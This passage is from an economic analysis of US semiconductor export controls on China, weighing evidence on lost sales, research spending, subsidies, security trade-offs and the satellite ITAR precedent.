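McKinsey's estimate of $540 million for a 5-nanometre design helps to show which projects a ban would stop:

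- If the firm expects to earn $5 billion from it outside China and $500 million inside, before design costs, a ban lowers the profit but leaves the project well worth doing.
- If it expects $500 million outside China and $100 million inside, the project makes $60 million with Chinese sales and loses $40 million without them. A ban kills it.

By this reasoning, the leading firms' main products are safe, and the damage falls on projects that were barely worthwhile. These may be small products for narrow markets or risky ideas whose value is still hard to estimate.

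Nvidia's recent behaviour is consistent with this. According to the Institute for Progress, the company used to release a new generation of AI chips every two or three years and now does so about once a year. It sped up while the controls tightened. The AI boom is the obvious reason, so the faster schedule does not prove that the controls were harmless. But they evidently did not stop Nvidia from racing its competitors.

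Demanding customers bring firms revenue and also help them innovate. Critics of the controls worry that Chinese chipmakers will now learn from the buyers American firms have lost. Schumacher replies that American firms kept the customers and partners that matter most, including the largest data-centre operators and TSMC. He suggests this may explain his finding that research did not fall at affected chip firms relative to others, but he did not test it separately.

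Competition does not cancel the effect of market size that the French and drug-industry studies found. A firm can keep competing while running fewer projects or hiring fewer engineers for each one.

This argument is stronger than the one about supply because rivalry would continue in a downturn, though expected demand would hold up less well. In the second example above, a project that is viable today on sales outside China could become marginal if data-centre spending fell, and its viability would then depend on Chinese customers. The argument is also weak for a firm that sells mainly to Chinese manufacturers, because its most important competition was for customers it can no longer serve.

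### Subsidies

Governments have given money to the chip industry while restricting its sales. The US CHIPS Act of August 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research programmes, mostly over five years. It also created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. The European Union, Japan and South Korea have their own programmes. Schumacher suggests that such support encouraged firms even before much of the money arrived, because it signalled that governments would keep backing the industry.

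The research money comes to about $2.2 billion a year. That is more than the $1.5 billion of annual research that the lost Huawei sales estimated by ITIF would have financed, but only about a sixth of the $13.6 billion that would be lost under full decoupling in ITIF's model. The comparison overstates how much the subsidies replace lost company research, because much of the money goes to public programmes and shared facilities, which can increase research in the country without restoring any company's budget.

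Most of the support also goes to firms that build factories. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and pay others to make them, so a factory grant does little for their research. Equipment makers gain more because subsidised factories buy their machines. A small designer that has lost Huawei as a customer may get no support.

A subsidy also does not necessarily reduce the amount of research lost to the control. Congress passed the CHIPS Act two months before the October 2022 rules. If it would have passed the Act anyway, then without the rules the industry would have had both the subsidies and the Chinese sales. In that case, the subsidies help explain why research stayed high, but the control still reduced research by as much as it would have without them.

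Grants have the advantage of not depending on the AI boom. A government could raise them in a slump, when firms would most need the help, though it would have to choose to do so. Washington's terms for Nvidia's Chinese business instead take money from the company. At the 25 per cent share that Trump announced for the H200, $2.4 billion of sales would give the Treasury $600 million that Nvidia could otherwise have spent on research or returned to its shareholders.

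## The case that a loss at home is worth bearing if the rival loses more

A government can accept that export controls reduce research at home and still defend them if they slow the rival more. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out this aim in September 2022, a month before the October rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", needing to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

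Under the older policy, an American firm could sell China a chip once the United States had a sufficiently better one, and the revenue helped pay to develop the next. Under Sullivan's aim, slowing China is worthwhile even when the American lead is comfortable. In the same speech, he promoted the CHIPS Act and efforts to attract foreign scientists, so he did not treat research at home as expendable. But he did not say how much research or income the country should give up for a longer lead.

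The lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader's chips score 100 on some measure, the follower's score 80, and both gain 10 points a year. The lead is two years. A control then costs the leader one point of progress in its first year:

- If the follower gains only 5 points, the scores are 109 and 85. At its new pace the follower needs almost five years to close the gap.
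- If the follower finds other suppliers and still gains 10 points, the scores are 109 and 90, and the lead has shrunk to 1.9 years.

### Putting a price on security

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, represent a government's aims as the sum of two terms. One is what its people gain from consumption, and the other covers aims such as national security. If the government judges security by its technological advantage, a simple version is:

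value = income + *s* × gap

Here the gap is measured in months of progress at the normal pace, and *s* is the income the government would give up for one more month. A control is worthwhile if

*s* × [(1 − *r*) × *D* − *h*] > *C*

where *D* is how far the rival would fall back if it lost the supply completely, *r* is the share of that loss that other suppliers make good, *h* is how far the home country falls back, and *C* is the income it loses.

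Suppose an export control delays research at home by one month and would delay the rival's by 12 months if the rival had no other suppliers. Without other suppliers, the control widens the gap between the two countries by 11 months. If other suppliers replace half of what the rival lost, the gap widens by only five months. If they replace more than eleven-twelfths, the gap narrows, and the more a government cares about security, the more reason it has to drop the control.

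Security matters in this argument because the two countries might come into conflict. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, model a technology leader and a laggard that divide their resources between arms and ordinary goods. Technology that makes the laggard more productive can also help it to arm. In the model, neither country would object to sharing technology if peace were certain.

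### A government that wants only higher income

An export control might benefit the country that imposes it even if the government gives no weight to security. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) ask whether a government that maximises its country's real income could gain by making a foreign industry less productive. They call this sabotage and cite Sullivan's speech as an example.

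In their basic model two countries, Home and Foreign, trade many goods, and buyers choose the cheaper producer. Take a good that costs 100 to make at Home and 90 in Foreign:

- Sabotage raises Foreign's cost to 95. Home still imports the good and pays 5 more for it. No production moves, so Home is worse off.
- Sabotage raises Foreign's cost to 120. Home now makes the good itself and pays 10 more than before. But demand for Home's workers rises, their wages rise relative to Foreign's, and they can afford more of everything else that Home imports.

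For sabotage that moves a small share *ε* of all goods to Home, the net gain in income is approximately

*ε* × [1 / ((1 + *θ*)(1 − *m*)) − log(Home's cost ÷ Foreign's cost)]

where *m* is the share of Home's spending that goes on imports and *θ* is the trade elasticity, a measure of how strongly trade responds to relative costs. If *θ* is 4 and *m* is a fifth, the benefit from higher wages is 0.25. The cost of making the good less efficiently is 0.11 when Foreign's original cost was 90, so sabotage pays. If Foreign could make the good for 70, the cost would be 0.36, and Home would do better to leave it alone.

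Liu and colleagues then apply a fuller version of their model to chips, 57 per cent of which the United States imports. They find that partial sabotage lowers American income, while comprehensive sabotage raises it. Both effects are a fraction of 1 per cent because chips make up only about 0.5 per cent of consumption. With a high trade elasticity, even comprehensive sabotage raises income by less than a small improvement in foreign productivity would.

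The calculation is weak support for controls on China alone, because "Foreign" in it means the whole world outside the United States, and Liu and colleagues put China's share of the chip market at 22 per cent. If controls crippled every Chinese chip factory, much of the work could move to Taiwan or South Korea, and American buyers would pay more without the United States gaining the production. Liu and colleagues also assume that sabotage costs Home nothing. Washington carries it out by forbidding American firms to sell chips and machines, so the model omits the lost sales that critics of the controls complain about.

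### Influence over other countries

Clayton and colleagues' *The Great Game* (2026) accounts for the trade lost to export controls. In its model, American firms sell chips to Chinese firms, which use them to make products such as AI that compete with American products worldwide. The US government maximises American firms' profits plus the concessions it can win from other countries by threatening to withhold American technology.

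The United States can demand more from a country in exchange for access to American AI if that country would do worse without it. Suppose a country gains 100 from using both American and Chinese AI, and would gain 70 from Chinese AI alone. The United States can demand concessions worth up to 30. An export control makes Chinese AI more expensive, which lowers the two gains to 95 and 50, so the United States can now demand up to 45. The United States comes out ahead if it loses less than 15 in profit on chip sales.

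The case for containing China is strongest when Chinese and American AI are close substitutes, because Chinese AI is then a good fallback for a country that refuses Washington's demands. If the two served different purposes, the United States would do better to sell chips at a profitable price. In the model, the United States uses a surcharge on exports, which is closer to the 25 per cent share of H200 sales that Trump announced than to a ban.

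Clayton and colleagues make two assumptions that may overstate how well controls work and understate their cost to the United States. The first is that Chinese firms need a fixed quantity of American chips for each unit of output and cannot switch to Huawei's. The second is that the United States has a fixed stock of chips and can always use the unsold ones at home for the same value, as if the shortage of AI chips were permanent. They sketch an extension in which the rival invests in its own chips, but they do not solve it.

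### Leadership as a goal

*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* (Lam and Santacreu, 2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a model in which innovation responds to policy. In the model, firms license their technology to foreign companies in return for royalties. When relations between two countries worsen, the foreign company is more likely to break the contract. The owner charges higher royalties to cover the risk, and fewer companies use the technology under licence. Both changes affect how much an invention earns.

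In the October 2025 version, Lam and Santacreu found no reason for export controls if the US government cared only about consumption. If it also valued its technological leadership over China, controls could be worth their cost. They then allowed the probability of Chinese retaliation to rise as the controls became stricter, and the best policy was stricter than free trade but short of a full ban. The following invented figures show how this can happen, with retaliation costing the home country 20 if it comes:

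| Strictness of control | Security gain | Cost at home | Chance of retaliation | Net gain without retaliation | Net gain with retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A quarter | 10 | 3 | 5% | 7 | 6 |
| Half | 18 | 6 | 15% | 12 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 24 | 9 | 40% | 15 | 7 |
| Full ban | 29 | 13 | 80% | 16 | 0 |

A full ban would be best here if China could not retaliate. Given the risk that it will, the government should stop about halfway to a ban. Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" is therefore the right aim only if stricter controls add little to that risk or the government values the lead very highly.

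In their February 2026 revision, Lam and Santacreu add that a more divided world grows more slowly in the long run. The abstract of their July 2026 revision no longer mentions export controls. In it, they report that a smaller market lowers the return on frontier technology, as ITIF argues, but that higher royalties can shift innovation towards the leading country. This shift may be weaker for chips, because a firm barred from selling a chip earns nothing from the lost customer, whereas a firm that licenses a design can raise its royalty.

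### Other suppliers and the case for acting with allies

Whatever weight a government gives to security, a control fails if the rival can easily buy or make a replacement. Clayton and colleagues' *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026) shows that the harm a country can threaten rises disproportionately as it approaches complete control of an input. In a standard demand model of the kind they use, losing a supplier multiplies the cost of that type of input by

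(1 − share)^(−1/(*σ* − 1))

where the share is the proportion of the buyer's spending that went to the lost supplier, and *σ* measures how easily the buyer can switch.

| Share of supply cut off | Cost multiplied by, if switching is hard (*σ* = 3) | Cost multiplied by, if switching is easier (*σ* = 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 85% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.8 |

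Suppose American firms supply half of the machines that China buys for one step in chipmaking, and firms in allied countries supply another 45 per cent. Where switching is hard, a control by Washington alone raises the cost to China by about 40 per cent, while a joint control with the allies raises it to more than four times its original level. American firms lose the same Chinese sales in both cases, but a joint control also keeps allied competitors from taking those sales and spending the proceeds on research. A unilateral control can still work where American firms supply almost everything, or where foreign suppliers depend on American parts that Washington can withhold.

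Allied governments have to be willing to give up their own firms' sales. Chorzempa (2020), an economist at the Peterson Institute, argued that controls work best against well-defined security threats that other supplier countries also recognise. He thought other countries were unlikely to help hold back China's technological development in general. Sullivan called cooperation with allies a pillar of his strategy, but the more broadly he pursues the lead, the harder allies are to persuade. He also described the policy as a "high fence around a small yard", quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the lessons of CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated Cold War export controls. Allies can more easily accept controls that cover only advanced technology with military uses.

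Washington can also compel foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, which closes the gap faster but gives those firms a reason to remove American technology from their products. Even a small alternative can greatly weaken American leverage. Clayton and colleagues write in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that a fall in control from 95 to 85 per cent gives the target meaningful options. They therefore argue that a dominant country can gain by credibly limiting its demands, so that others have less reason to build substitutes.

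Export controls give China a strong reason to develop replacements for American technology. Using company statements, Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms increased their research in response to the chip controls. A contributor to CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead* calls the controls "a self-inflicted wound" for this reason. In the same debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman defend them as protection against a widening set of threats from China. Those threats are a good reason to give security a high weight, but the controls must still slow China by more than its efforts to replace American technology speed it up.

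### Retaliation

China also supplies things that American firms need. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that both countries could end up less secure as Beijing develops its own export controls. It also notes that Washington now negotiates over controls in trade deals.

*The Great Game* includes a simple account of such a negotiation, in which the United States threatens to withhold chips and China threatens to withhold rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. If the two have equal bargaining power, the side that would lose more if talks failed pays the other side half the difference between their losses. If China would lose 40 and the United States 30, China pays 5. If a tighter limit on rare earths raised the American loss to 60, the United States would pay 10.

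A supporter of controls can reply that such threats are rarely carried out, since both sides gain from a settlement. But in a settlement, each side also withdraws its own threat. The more Washington relaxes a chip control to win concessions, the less the control helps preserve its lead.

### Research at home in the models

A model can leave out any fall in research by firms at home and still show that a control raises national income. Liu and colleagues take Home's productivity as given, and their firms make no profit from which to fund research. *The Great Game* also leaves out this effect, by fixing the stock of chips. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that sales to China might help American chip firms become more productive, but they include economies of scale only for the products made with the chips. In the formula above, *h* is therefore zero by assumption.

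Liu and colleagues reply that learning would strengthen their case, because production that moves to Home gives its firms more experience. This is true for a chip factory that replaces Chinese output, but a chip designer or machine maker that loses Chinese customers gains less experience.

ITIF's estimates give an idea of how large *h* could be. If progress falls in proportion to research, ITIF's 24 per cent cut would set the American industry back by almost three months a year, and the control would widen the gap only if it set China back by more than that. The lost Huawei sales would set the American industry back by no more than about eleven days a year. Unless the AI chip rules add a great deal to that, even a modest slowdown in China would widen the gap.

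## How much business home firms lose, and whether they replace it

ITIF and Boston Consulting Group both started from assumptions about how many sales companies would lose because of a control. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) instead measured what happened to American companies after Washington listed one of their Chinese customers. Their paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that put the stock-market loss at $130 billion. In the version revised in February 2025, the suppliers' sales fell by 8.6 per cent relative to similar firms. The suppliers did not make up for the lost Chinese customers in the three years after a listing.

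### Suppliers of listed Chinese companies

Crosignani and colleagues collected by hand the Chinese names on three US lists: the Entity List, the Unverified List and a list of military buyers. The Unverified List is a milder measure for buyers whose use of the goods BIS could not check. The three lists held 732 Chinese organisations, about a third of them universities and institutes. To identify the American firms that had been selling to them, the researchers used a commercial database of supplier and customer links, compiled from company filings, websites and news reports. Only 92 of the listed organisations had suppliers in the database.

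The analysis of company accounts covers 655 American exporters to China between 2007 and 2022, of which 126 had a customer that Washington listed. It uses a difference-in-differences design that follows each affected supplier from three years before the listing to three years after. The comparison firms were exporters to China of similar size in the same industry that had no listed customer at that point. Because both groups sold to China, the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 should have affected them similarly. Washington added names in many rounds, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have used firms already hurt by one round as the benchmark for the next. The researchers therefore built a separate comparison for each round and pooled the results.

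| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar firms |
| --- | --- |
| Sales | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit, as a share of assets | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Cash flow, as a share of assets | Down by a fifth of its average level |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Term loans from large banks | About −47% |
| Credit lines from large banks | No significant change |

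The suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They ended relations with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 per cent more often than the comparison firms did. They also took on fewer new Chinese customers. The paper's text gives that fall as 60 to 68 per cent, but the coefficients in its tables imply 38 to 41 per cent. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared further listings, or liability if an unlisted buyer passed the goods on to a listed one.

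New customers elsewhere did not make up for the lost ones. The total number of customers fell by about 13 per cent. The number of American customers did not rise, and neither did the shares of customers in the European Union and in allied Asian countries. On this evidence, Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the study, argues that American suppliers cannot easily find other buyers. Customer counts do not include larger orders from existing buyers, but sales figures do, and sales also fell.

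The estimated 8.6 per cent fall in sales is imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 3 to 14 per cent, and it looks high for the kind of firm involved. On average, only 9.4 per cent of an affected supplier's customers were Chinese. If all customers bought equal amounts, such a fall would mean that the supplier had lost nearly all its Chinese business. The figure is possible because some listed buyers, such as Huawei, were far larger than a typical customer, but the true loss may well be in the lower half of the range.

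Crosignani and colleagues do not estimate the effect on research spending. They take the steady capital spending as a sign that the firms' long-term opportunities had not changed much and that the firms adjusted by cutting jobs. Those jobs could have been in research or in sales, but the study does not show which.

### What investors expected

The share-price part of the study covers 250 cases, from 2010 to 2022, in which Washington listed a customer of one of 156 American suppliers. Over the 20 days after the announcement, the average abnormal return was −2.5 per cent, a loss of $857 million per supplier. Multiplying that loss by 156 suppliers gives the total of about $130 billion. This total covers more than a decade of listings, so it is not an estimate of what the October 2022 rules cost. Returns varied widely, and in a quarter of the cases the supplier's abnormal return was +2.4 per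 cent or better.

Another event study, the 2025 conference poster *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found a loss of similar size. It reports an abnormal return of −2.93 per cent for American suppliers of companies on the Entity List and +3.48 per cent for those companies' Chinese suppliers. Both studies draw on the Entity List, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. The poster starts counting ten days before the announcement, which may explain part of the small difference between them. Allen (2021), in *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?*, also argued that sanctions on Chinese technology companies affect the value of their American suppliers.

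### How far the New York Fed results reach

Most of the listings in the study came before October 2022, and all of them restricted named buyers. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of the rules that stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to anyone in China. The results are also averages across firms of very different sizes.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Washington often listed a Chinese company several times, adding subsidiaries as it discovered them. The main regressions leave out 17 of the 156 cases because a later listing brought a larger fall in the supplier's share price than the first. Crosignani and colleagues explain that the first listings in these cases covered few goods or only a minor subsidiary. That is a reasonable motive, but the rule removes cases partly because investors saw little harm in them, which tends to raise the estimated damage.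 The researchers report similar but noisier results with all the cases included. Suppliers therefore probably lost sales, but 8.6 per cent is not a precise measure of how much.

### Who took the orders

Listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers faster than those suppliers replaced the lost customers. According to Crosignani and colleagues, the listed companies formed 49 to 60 per cent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than comparable companies did, and their total number of suppliers did not fall. Firms in allied countries that already sold to the listed companies had sales 14 to 17 per cent higher than those of similar firms. These figures don't measure whether the replacements were as good as the American products, but they are consistent with ITIF's concern that the lost revenue would go to competitors, including those in friendly countries.

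Countries that share export controls might buy more from each other. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* found that joint members of export control regimes traded more with one another between 1965 and 2010, by about as much as a preferential trade agreement would add. However, countries that trust each other enough to share controls may trade more anyway. The finding also covers total trade, so it does not show that a supplier that loses a customer such as Huawei can replace it with a buyer in another member country.

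*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, studies the controls that the New York Fed left out. It excludes the Entity List and covers four rounds of rules that restricted particular products for all Chinese buyers, from June 2020 to the tightening that took effect in November 2023. Its data are monthly exports of 32 types of chips, wafers and chipmaking machines from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024.

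The method adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. With invented numbers, it works like this:

- Exports of a controlled chip fall by 10 per cent to China and rise by 10 per cent to other countries, a gap of −20 points.
- Exports of an uncontrolled product rise by 5 per cent to China and by 10 per cent to other countries, a gap of −5 points.
- The estimated effect of the control is −20 − (−5) = −15 points.

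The second line removes the effect of anything that made China a weaker market for all semiconductor products, such as an economic slowdown.

Bonnet and colleagues found that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21.6 per cent in their preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant, and by 36 per cent when they counted only continuing trade. They compare this to an export tax of 4 to 7 per cent. American exports of chipmaking machines did not change significantly, but other countries' exports of them to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion above their annual average before the controls. The European Union's rose by 139 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent. Under a stricter check for shifts in Chinese demand, the 66 per cent increase fell to about 37 per cent.

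Despite the result for American machines, American equipment makers may still have lost sales. In December 2023 China imported nearly twice as much chipmaking equipment as a year earlier, and the American share of that market fell. Without the controls, American firms might have shared in the growth. Their loss is hard to estimate because the controls themselves caused part of that growth. Chinese factories made some purchases from Dutch and Japanese suppliers early because they expected those governments to impose restrictions too.

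Customs data also don't show everything American chip companies lost. An Nvidia chip shipped to China from TSMC's factories in Taiwan counts as a Taiwanese export. Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 25.8 per cent, and part of that was probably business lost by American firms, which the estimate for exports from the United States leaves out. On the other hand, American chip exports to China had begun to fall in the second half of 2021, before the strictest rules, so the comparisons may not have fully removed other causes of the decline.

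### A study that found no fall in exports

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, found no evidence that controls had reduced American exports to China. They used monthly data on exports to 231 countries from 2017 to 2021 to test whether controlled products did worse in China than elsewhere. In most versions of the test, the controlled products did no worse, and in some they did better. Chinese tariffs did reduce American exports, by about 2.9 per cent for each extra percentage point of tariff in one estimate.

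Controlled products are hard to identify because customs officers and export-control officials use different codes. Deseatnicov and colleagues had to match the codes by hand, helped by a German government list and language software. Their broadest matches treated about 40 per cent of American exports to China as controlled, but only 0.72 per cent of all American exports to China in 2022, or $1.1 billion, went out under a BIS licence. That figure leaves out blocked sales, but it suggests how narrow the controls were. If a customs code covers $100 million of goods, and a control stops the $2 million that are advanced enough to need a licence, ordinary growth in the rest will hide the loss.

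The researchers also suggest that firms selling uncontrolled goods under the same code may have shipped more in case Washington later restricted those goods. Much of the tightening before 2022 came from listing more Chinese buyers, which does not change a product's code, and the data end ten months before the October 2022 rules. The study is therefore good evidence that the earlier controls did not cause a broad fall in trade, but weak evidence about firms that sold advanced products or supplied Huawei.

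### Losses in other markets

In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) used customs records to follow American firms affected by the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. These firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended. They also exported less to other countries, instead of making up the lost sales there. Their exports of other products fell too, and their average payroll was lower.

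These restrictions are probably the ones that the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed in August 2014 on equipment for deepwater, Arctic and shale oil and gas projects. If so, the collapse in oil prices later that year is a possible alternative explanation, because it would have hurt makers of drilling equipment everywhere. A fair comparison would be between firms that depended equally on oil.

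A loss in one market could still plausibly spread to others. An exporter may rely on one sales team, distributor or compliance department for many products and countries, and a smaller volume of trade makes each of these harder to pay for. The New York Fed study found something similar when suppliers gave up unlisted Chinese customers. *Food Fight*, Basker and Kamal's companion study of Russia's own ban on food imports that year, found that American exporters' responses differed substantially according to how much they had relied on Russian buyers.

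Such indirect losses help explain why the estimates for China differ. The European Commission paper measured a 21.6 per cent fall in chip shipments to China, while the New York Fed measured an 8.6 per cent fall in suppliers' sales to all customers. A 21.6 per cent fall in Chinese sales would reduce a firm's total sales by 8.6 per cent only if it had made 40 per cent of them in China, and few affected suppliers were that dependent. Either most of them lost a larger share of their Chinese business or lost business elsewhere, or the New York Fed's estimate is too high. A supplier of a listed company is also more exposed than the average exporter, since it may lose its main Chinese customer outright.

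The Census Bureau paper reports that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, which is a reason to expect the total cost to grow.

### Commercial satellites after 1999

None of these studies follows firms long enough to show whether a lost market returns. Commercial satellites provide a longer record. In 1998 Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. From 1999 makers had to sell them under the State Department's rules for arms exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The aim was to keep satellite technology from China, but the rules also applied to sales to allies. After an official review in 2012, the government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's milder controls in 2014.

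American manufacturers lost market share soon after the change, though the available figures differ on how much. Via Satellite (2000), a trade magazine, counted contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported a 2001 study of California's industry. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) gave industry-association figures, The Space Review compared averages before and after the change, and Breaking Defense cited a CSIS estimate.

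| Source | Earlier American share | Later American share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Via Satellite, contracts | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Los Angeles Times | 75% (1999) | 45% (2000) |
| Via Satellite, association figures | 61% (2000) | 41% (2005) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (average since) |
| Breaking Defense | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

The table gives shares of 38, 45 and 61 per cent for 2000. Some figures are based on contracts and others probably on revenue, which arrives over several years as a satellite is built. A few large orders can also change the share a lot in a single year. The share clearly fell, but the difference between the highest early figure and the lowest late one is not a reliable measure of the rules' effect.

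Estimates of lost sales vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, which was campaigning for looser rules, put the cost to satellite manufacturers at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR Free* cites a survey in which space companies reported $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year. The survey counted sales that companies knew they had lost through licensing problems, so it would have missed foreign buyers who never asked an American firm for a price.

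The survey figure was 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 per cent of its total revenue, because most of its customers were at home. According to a Breaking Defense article critical of the rules, they had left an industry "sustained almost exclusively by U.S. military purchases". Strong demand at home can therefore keep an industry's revenue up while it loses its position abroad. The losses also fell on a minority of firms. In a later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security, only 26 per cent of respondents in the space industry used the export control system to sell space products and services abroad.

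The satellite market also changed around 1999, when the export rules did. World revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite. A shrinking market explains lower American sales better than it explains a lower American share, unless demand fell most for the satellites that American firms specialised in. European manufacturers were also becoming stronger competitors. The State Department had also controlled satellites before 1992, according to an earlier essay in The Space Review, but strict rules did less damage then, at a time when American firms dominated the market and buyers had few other suppliers.

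The evidence that the rules contributed to the fall in American market share is strongest for Chinese buyers. After 1999, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules and instead placed more than six orders with European and Israeli manufacturers. The Space Review valued the lost American business at $1.5 billion to $3 billion, but accepted that the controls were not the only cause of the fall in market share. Foreign firms also learned to make parts they had once bought from the United States, such as radios and star trackers (cameras a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing). They kept that ability after the United States relaxed the rules in 2014. Some European manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts that would bring them under the American rules.

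The Foreign Service Journal (2025) uses the satellite case as a warning about today's export controls. The warning applies only in part, because the satellite rules made it harder to sell to allies, while American firms can still sell AI chips freely in most allied markets. European companies could already build complete satellites in 1999, but Chinese buyers of AI chips have had no foreign equivalent to Nvidia. Chipmaking equipment is the closer parallel, because Dutch and Japanese manufacturers already had machines to sell when the American controls began.

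## Whether home firms' research spending and results fall

Few studies of export controls measure research. The New York Fed study that found an 8.6 per cent fall in suppliers' sales does not estimate research spending, and the European Commission's paper covers only trade. The findings differ among the studies that do measure research. Two that focus on the semiconductor industry found no fall in research spending. Three that followed American suppliers of restricted foreign companies found weaker research results, and one also found a large cut in research spending.

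Profits are easier to measure than research, but they are a poor substitute for it. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) compared American companies exposed to the Huawei listing with their peers, using a sample of 545 firms from 2015 to 2023. It found no significant overall effect on return on assets (profit divided by assets). Neither the suppliers that left Huawei nor those that stayed did significantly worse than their peers. However, a firm can keep its profit up by cutting research spending, which is an expense. If a supplier loses $6 million of gross profit on its Huawei sales and cuts its research budget by the same amount, its profit does not change.

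The firms also chose how to respond, which makes the averages harder to interpret. Suppliers with many other customers in Huawei's industry were more likely to stop supplying Huawei, so those that left were best placed to find new business. Some firms with little debt even began supplying Huawei after the listing, through sales that the rules allowed or BIS licensed. Their return on assets was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than that of their peers. They presumably entered because they expected to do well, so their results don't show how a listing affects a typical supplier.

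### Thirty chip companies before and after the controls

Schumacher's study for CSIS comes closest to a direct test for the chip industry. He read transcripts of earnings calls from the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index on 30 September 2024 and sorted the companies by what their managers had told investors about the controls. The Huawei listing of May 2019 had affected one group, the rules of October 2022 had affected another, and the rest served as the comparison. Two companies were in both affected groups.

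Schumacher compared total research spending in the two years before each control with the total in the two years after. He weighted every company equally so that the largest would not dominate the result.

| Change between the two periods | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending, Huawei listing of 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings, Huawei listing of 2019 | +21% | +12% |
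| Research spending, rules of October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

He could not compare patents after October 2022, because applications become public only 18 months after filing. He also found no case in which managers told investors that the Huawei listing had reduced innovation. That is weak evidence, since managers have good reasons to sound confident to them.

Schumacher offers the AI boom as one likely explanation for the 68 per cent figure, and does not argue that the October 2022 rules helped research. The rules covered AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips, so they mostly affected companies selling the products in greatest demand. When he compared affected companies with unaffected ones, he was therefore also largely comparing companies in the boom with companies outside it.

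A boom this large could easily hide some harm. A 68 per cent rise from one two-year period to the next is about 30 per cent a year. If the affected companies' research spending would have grown by 35 per cent a year without the controls, it would have risen by 82 per cent, and their actual spending would be about 8 per cent below that level. Nobody knows whether 35 per cent is the right figure, and it cannot be estimated from the unaffected companies because they sold different products.

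The choice of companies also makes a reassuring result more likely. Schumacher started from the index's membership in September 2024, almost two years after the October 2022 rules and more than five years after the Huawei listing. The sample would therefore omit any company that had shrunk too much to stay in the index by then and include any that had grown enough to join. The index also excludes small suppliers, which have the least cash to protect their research.

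The comparison around the Huawei listing is fairer because it mostly avoids the AI boom, but it could still miss a modest effect. If the affected companies would otherwise have raised research by 37 per cent, a 5 per cent cut from that higher level would have left the 30 per cent rise that Schumacher observed. With only 30 companies divided into groups, a few unusual ones could produce a difference of that size by chance. The patent figures are even less informative about the listing's effect. The French exporters discussed earlier took two to five years to patent more after their markets grew, so many of the patents that chip companies filed by 2021 probably came from research begun before the listing.

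Compton (2026), in *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls*, also found no significant effect of the October 2022 rules on research spending. The study is an undergraduate thesis at the University of South Carolina and uses a difference-in-differences design. It has the same problem as Schumacher's study, because firms exposed to the rules were also exposed to the boom. A non-significant result is also compatible with a moderate fall in spending, unless the margin of error is narrow.

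Compton's measure of research results is even weaker. It is an accounting item called "other intangibles", which includes patents, trademarks and copyrights. Under American accounting rules, a company records a patent it buys as an asset but records most of its own research costs as an expense. A firm's inventors could therefore become much more or less productive with little effect on this figure.

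### Suppliers that lost a listed customer

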